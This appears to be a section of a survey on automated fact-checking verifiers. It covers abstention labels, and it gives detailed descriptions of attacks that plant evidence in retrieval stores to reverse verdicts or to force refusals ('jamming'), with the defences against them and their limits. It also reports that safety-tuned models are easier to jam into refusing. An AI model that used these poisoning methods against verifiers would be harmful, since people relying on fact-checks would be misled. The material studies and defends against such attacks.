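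A proof also can't show that the tool was right. Ren altered tables to contradict common knowledge, for example by setting Italy's GDP to $50. On 20 questions about tables with such extreme changes, EG-VAR followed the altered table every time, while Sonnet with the same tools did so 16 times and otherwise gave the real-world answer. The test measured faithfulness to the source, so following the table was the intended behaviour. In fact-checking, though, EG-VAR would attach a valid proof to a false statement whenever the table was wrong.

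The proof guarantees that the answer follows from the recorded results under the system's assumptions. Those assumptions cover the tools and the rules for what each table cell means, which a pipeline of language models produced in advance. A proof about a total would therefore still pass if the total was calculated from data that had been truncated without warning.

A second source might reveal the error, but Ren tested only questions about single tables. Ren leaves combining several sources to future work and proposes downgrading an answer from "verified" to "supported" when the sources disagree.

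### The labels that systems avoid

Benchmarks can discourage abstention. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven teams that checked 1,000 claims from 2024. Their systems had to use open models on a single graphics card and average no more than a minute per claim. A label earned credit only if the retrieved evidence covered more than half of the facts in the reference evidence.

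| Reference label | Share of claims | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 71.9% | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Supported | 22.2% | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Not enough evidence | 4.2% | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | 1.7% | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Four of the seven teams scored zero on both of the rare labels. One of those teams, EFC, assigned these labels by measuring how similar the evidence was, without using a language model. That saved time, but text similarity depends more on a passage's subject than on whether it supports the claim.

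Some teams never used the two labels, which lowers a score only slightly on such a test because the labels together apply to 5.9% of the claims. On the other claims, an abstention earns the same zero as a wrong verdict, so guessing carries no extra penalty. A system that scores well may therefore be badly suited to settings where false verdicts do more harm than abstentions.

The low scores partly reflect poor search, since even supported claims averaged only 0.22. But Akhtar and colleagues also asked people to label a sample of about 200 claims using the evidence the systems had retrieved. The systems had given a decisive verdict in 70% of the cases where people found the evidence insufficient and 88% of those where people found it conflicting. Both groups are small, but the people and the systems had the same evidence, so missing evidence doesn't explain why their verdicts differed.

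### No evidence, conflicting evidence and tool failure

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to abstain. Ambiguity rejection applies when a case fits more than one label, and novelty rejection applies when the classifier has seen few or no similar cases. Conflicting and missing evidence are similar reasons for a verifier to withhold a verdict, but a verifier can also lack an answer because a tool failed.

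Abstention can also depend on the prompt. In the tests for *HALLMARK*, a different prompt raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet answered "uncertain" from 2.0% to 8.7%. The database program, however, abstained because its databases had no matching record. Reviewers need to know why each abstention occurred, because a missing record calls for checking another database, while an "uncertain" answer from a model may only call for a clearer prompt.

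A verifier should therefore give the reason for an abstention as part of its output:

| Output | When it applies | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | The tools worked but found nothing that settles the claim | Try other sources, or wait if the event is recent |
| Conflicting evidence | Usable results point both ways and leave the probability between the thresholds | Show both sides, and check whether they refer to the same date and definition |
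| Tool failed | A tool that could change the verdict returned no usable result | Retry or replace the tool |

AVeriTeC has no label for tool failures such as timeouts, so a system tested on it has to report them as findings about the evidence.

A verifier can still give a verdict after a tool fails if no answer from that tool would change the verdict. To check this, it can calculate what it would conclude from each answer the tool could have given. Suppose the claim starts at even odds, A and C independently support it, and B times out. The probability that the claim is true is 98.8%, and it would still be 91% if B had refuted the claim, so the verdict is "supported" either way. If A and B support the claim and C times out, the probability is 95%, but a refutation from C would lower it to 52%. The verifier should then report "tool failed", give the 95% as a provisional estimate, and call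 C again.

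## Evidence planted to mislead or block a verifier

A verifier decides whether to abstain using probabilities based on error rates measured on ordinary claims, where sources are wrong by accident. Someone who plants false evidence chooses which claim to target, so those rates no longer apply. The attacker may want to force a wrong verdict or an abstention. In published tests, a few planted texts reversed about half of a verifier's correct verdicts. Judging each source separately limits the damage, but only while genuine sources outnumber planted ones.

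### How a hostile source differs from a faulty one

In the running example, tool C wrongly refutes 5% of true claims. If an attacker targets a true claim and controls the page that C will read, C may refute that claim almost every time. A refutation from C is then about as likely for a true claim as for a false one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1, but the verifier still counts it as 19 to 1 against the claim.

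An attacker can also imitate several independent sources. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, gave Qwen2.5-72B ten passages per question, six of them planted to support the same wrong answer. The model gave the planted answer 4.0% of the time when the six were near-copies of one another and 22.8% of the time when they were worded differently.

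Finally, an attacker can adapt to the defence. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a contest over several rounds between a search agent and an attacking program. In each round, the agent received a description of the attacker's earlier methods, and the attacker then revised those methods by comparing its successes with its failures.

### Forcing a wrong verdict

*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacked DEFAME and InFact, two fact-checking agents that split a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each. The attacker couldn't see the agents' code or models, but could submit a claim, read the verdict and its explanation, and add short texts to the evidence store for that claim. The attack produced false evidence for each part of the claim and concentrated on the parts that mattered most in the explanation.

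The test gave each agent AVeriTeC claims it had already labelled correctly, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. The stores held about 820 genuine items per claim, so a planted share of 1% is about eight texts.

| Agent | Planted texts, relative to genuine ones | Planted share of retrieved evidence | Verdicts reversed | Verdicts reversed or turned into abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | 1% | 64.8% | 42.4% | 55.8% |
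| DEFAME | 8% | 95.1% | 63.6% | 74.7% |
| InFact | 1% | 25.4% | 46.0% | 65.3% |
| InFact | 8% | 82.7% | 59.9% | 77.0% |

The first column of percentages understates the attacker's influence, because eight texts among hundreds made up nearly two thirds of what DEFAME retrieved. But both agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, with a setting that makes its output vary, so some verdicts might have changed without any attack.

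Explanations helped the attacker most when there were few texts to plant. With a 1% share, the reversal rate fell from 42.4% to 34.6% for DEFAME and from 46.0% to 33.6% for InFact when the attacker spread the texts evenly over the questions instead of following the explanation. A verifier that hides its reasoning would be harder to attack, but readers would have less reason to trust it.

He and colleagues tried three defences with the 1% share. Rewording the claim before checking it lowered reversals only to 39.4% for both agents. A filter for unnatural text couldn't separate planted from genuine evidence. Removing tight clusters of similar passages worked best, cutting reversals to about 26%, but the agents still lost about 47% of their correct verdicts, many of which became abstentions. Such filters can also remove useful evidence. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found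 that defences of this kind reduced successful attacks but also made systems substantially less useful on questions that depend on retrieval.

In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether genuine evidence in the same packet protects the judge. They planted one to five passages per claim, for 100 claims from each of four fact-checking datasets, and counted only full reversals. When they planted five passages and the packet could hold five, 84% to 90% of verdicts were reversed, depending on the type of model, but such a packet contains almost no genuine evidence. When the packet could hold ten, the rate was still 65% to 80%. A single planted passage among ten reversed 21% to 48% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

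A fake-news classifier labelled nearly all of the planted passages as real. Agents that searched the collection repeatedly also did badly, and their reversal rates rose from 37–65% to 88–94% as the number of planted passages grew. Wu and colleagues suggest that such agents tend to settle on a confident answer when the evidence conflicts.

More searching can help in other settings. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026), agents that searched for themselves endorsed fake brands less often than models that read a fixed set of pages, though the agents were sometimes modestly less useful. Agents that first accepted planted evidence but then verified it recovered in 81.8% of cases when the evidence was of the simplest kind and 66.7% when it was more sophisticated. These agents had a defensive prompt, which raised the rate of strict verification only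 from about 2% to 17%.

Planted text can also harm a verifier during training. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, contaminated 3.1% to 7.4% of the evidence collection used to train a verifier. The verifier's F1 score fell by up to 46.9%, even though the test evidence was clean. An earlier filter with a reported detection rate of 94% caught only 27% to 38% of the planted sentences, which were fluent. The researchers' own filter, which combines similarity in meaning and in wording, caught 70% to 86%.

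### Forcing an abstention

An attacker protecting a false claim may only need to prevent a verdict of "refuted", rather than secure one of "supported". In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) describe an attack of this kind, which they call *jamming*. They added one "blocker" document to a collection so that a question-answering system would retrieve it and then decline to answer, as if it lacked information or the answer were unsafe.

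The attacker in this study knew the exact question, could query the system repeatedly and could edit the planted document, but didn't know which models the system used. The system retrieved five documents per question, so most of its evidence remained genuine. Across six open models and two collections, the main method blocked 28% to 73% of the questions that the system had previously answered. A blocker made for one of these models worked on another at most 19% of the time. In a small test with ten questions, blockers made for GPT-4o worked on 10% and those for GPT-4o-mini on 30%.

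Jamming is hard to notice because language models often decline to answer for ordinary reasons, and a reader can't fact-check a refusal. Models that scored higher on a safety benchmark were more vulnerable, perhaps because the attack exploits their readiness to refuse. Jamming is even harder to notice in a fact-checking verifier, since "not enough information" is one of its normal labels.

An attack meant to make a verifier accept a false answer can also keep it from reaching the correct one, even when it doesn't accept the false one. After three rounds of the contest run by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on HotpotQA had fallen from 88% to 13% or less. It adopted the attacker's answer at most 11% of the time, so in most cases it must have given no answer or a different wrong one. GLM-5.1's accuracy fell only from 92% to about 80%.

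An abstention doesn't show that the model recognised the false evidence, either. Fasolino (2026, *In RAG We Trust?*) gave a small Llama model three passages per question and altered between zero and three of them. Abstentions rose from 31.3% with no altered passages to 62.9% with three. But 57.6% of the responses that repeated an altered value also declined to commit to an answer. The model abstained every time it received true but irrelevant passages, so a rise in abstentions could come from either an attack or a poor search. The test covered only 37 different questions.

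### Judging each source alone

When a judge reads all the passages together, one planted passage can change how it interprets the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence that prevents this by dividing the retrieved passages into groups, usually of one passage each, and asking the model for an answer from each group alone. A fixed rule then combines the answers. One version for free text keeps only keywords that appear in enough of the answers, while a majority vote is enough for fixed labels such as verdicts.

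Suppose ten sources vote 8 to 2 for "supported". If an attacker flips two of the eight, the vote is 6 to 4 and the verdict stands. Flipping three gives a 5-to-5 tie, and flipping four reverses the verdict. Each flip reduces the lead by two votes, so the verdict is safe if the original lead is more than twice the number of flipped sources.

Planting a new page can have the same effect as converting an existing one, because the new page may push a supporting page out of the packet.

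The calculation can also start from the observed vote. A verifier that sees an 8-to-2 vote can't tell whether any of the votes are planted, but if at most two are, the original sources would have produced the same verdict by at least 6 to 4. This holds whatever the planted pages contain, even if the attacker knows the rule.

Xiang and colleagues calculated how often RobustRAG was guaranteed to answer correctly when one of ten passages was planted. With Mistral 7B on 100 multiple-choice questions about the news, it was right 81% of the time without an attack and guaranteed to be right 71% of the time with one planted passage. For short free-text answers to news questions, the figures were 71% and 38%. Actual attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time against RobustRAG, while some had succeeded more than 90% of the time against an undefended system. With five planted passages out of ten, the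 guarantee disappeared.

### Later versions

RobustRAG's keyword method discards much of the text. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also gets a separate answer from each document, but then uses a second model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other. It selects the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie, and the language model reads that set together. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on general-knowledge questions when one of ten documents contained planted instructions.

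| Method | No attack | Attack in the top-ranked document | Attack in the lowest-ranked document |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG's guarantee requires that at most a fifth of the documents are planted and that the second model rarely misjudges contradictions. Under these conditions, the chance of selecting a planted document approaches zero as the number of documents grows, but this gives little assurance for a set of ten. If the second model made no mistakes, the method would tolerate any minority of planted documents.

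Preferring high-ranked results relies on attackers finding it hard to reach the top of a web search. In a collection ranked only by similarity to the question, reaching the top may be easy. In the tests by Shafran and colleagues, the blocker ranked first for 82% of questions in one collection and 50% in the other.

### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees assume a limit on the number of planted sources among those retrieved. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which filters out documents that look like outliers to a second model, assumes an honest majority. *PRA-RAG* (2026) justifies its limit by arguing that large-scale poisoning would cost too much. But the passages in the study by Wu and colleagues cost only about $0.013 each to write, so the protection has to come from the difficulty of publishing them where the verifier will find them. Planted texts made up 64.8% of the evidence DEFAME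 retrieved, so a majority vote would have offered no guarantee.

Genuine sources also count only if they address the claim. Suppose four of ten pages support a claim, one refutes it and five don't mention it. An attacker who replaces three of those five with pages that refute the claim gets a 4-to-4 tie, although seven of the ten pages are still genuine. This may be one reason voting passage by passage often made the attack by Wu and colleagues more successful.

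Copied sources weaken the guarantee further. If five of the eight supporting pages repeat one news agency report, an attacker who alters that report changes five votes at once, and 8 to 2 becomes 3 to 7. Counting the five pages as one source gives a more accurate vote of 4 to 2, which an attacker could turn into a tie by changing one source.

Attacker-made sources are harder to group because their common origin is hidden. In Lee and Kim's tests, a filter for overlapping words caught every group of near-copies but none of the reworded groups. A filter for similar meaning caught 98.6% of the reworded groups, but also flagged 12.1% of legitimate pairs of passages on the same topic. A stricter setting reduced those false flags to 1.8% but caught only 85.8% of the groups.

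Separating the passages also prevents the judge from combining facts. In the Acme example, none of the three passages settles the claim alone. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and applying the defence to each. Each simpler question then needs its own majority of genuine sources, and the attack by He and colleagues targets such sub-questions.

### Deception against silence

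A verifier can make deception harder by requiring more agreement before it gives a decisive verdict, but this makes blocking easier. The table shows how many of ten sources an attacker must convert to force an abstention or to reverse the verdict.

| Votes needed for a decisive verdict | Starting from 10 to 0: abstention / reversal | Starting from 8 to 2: abstention / reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 / 6 | 3 / 4 |
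| 8 | 3 / 8 | 1 / 6 |
| 10 | 1 / 10 | Already abstains / 8 |

If all ten sources originally agree, the number an attacker must control to reverse the verdict and the number needed to force an abstention always add up to 11, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. In the extreme case, where the verifier abstains on any conflict, an attacker would have to control all ten sources to reverse the verdict but needs only one planted document to make it abstain. More independent sources that address the claim would make both attacks harder.

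If a verifier has a default verdict, an attacker can trigger it by keeping the evidence unclear. CoVer labels every unclear post refuted, so an attacker who creates enough doubt about a true post gets it labelled false. Under an "any refutation wins" rule, a single convincing planted refutation can get a true claim labelled false.

A verifier that abstains because of a conflict could repeat the vote, leaving out one source each time. If removing one page would restore a decisive verdict, the verifier can send that page to a person for review. Discarding the page automatically would give an attacker another rule to exploit, since the lone dissenting page may be the only genuine one. However, an attacker who can easily block many claims can create more work than the reviewers can handle.
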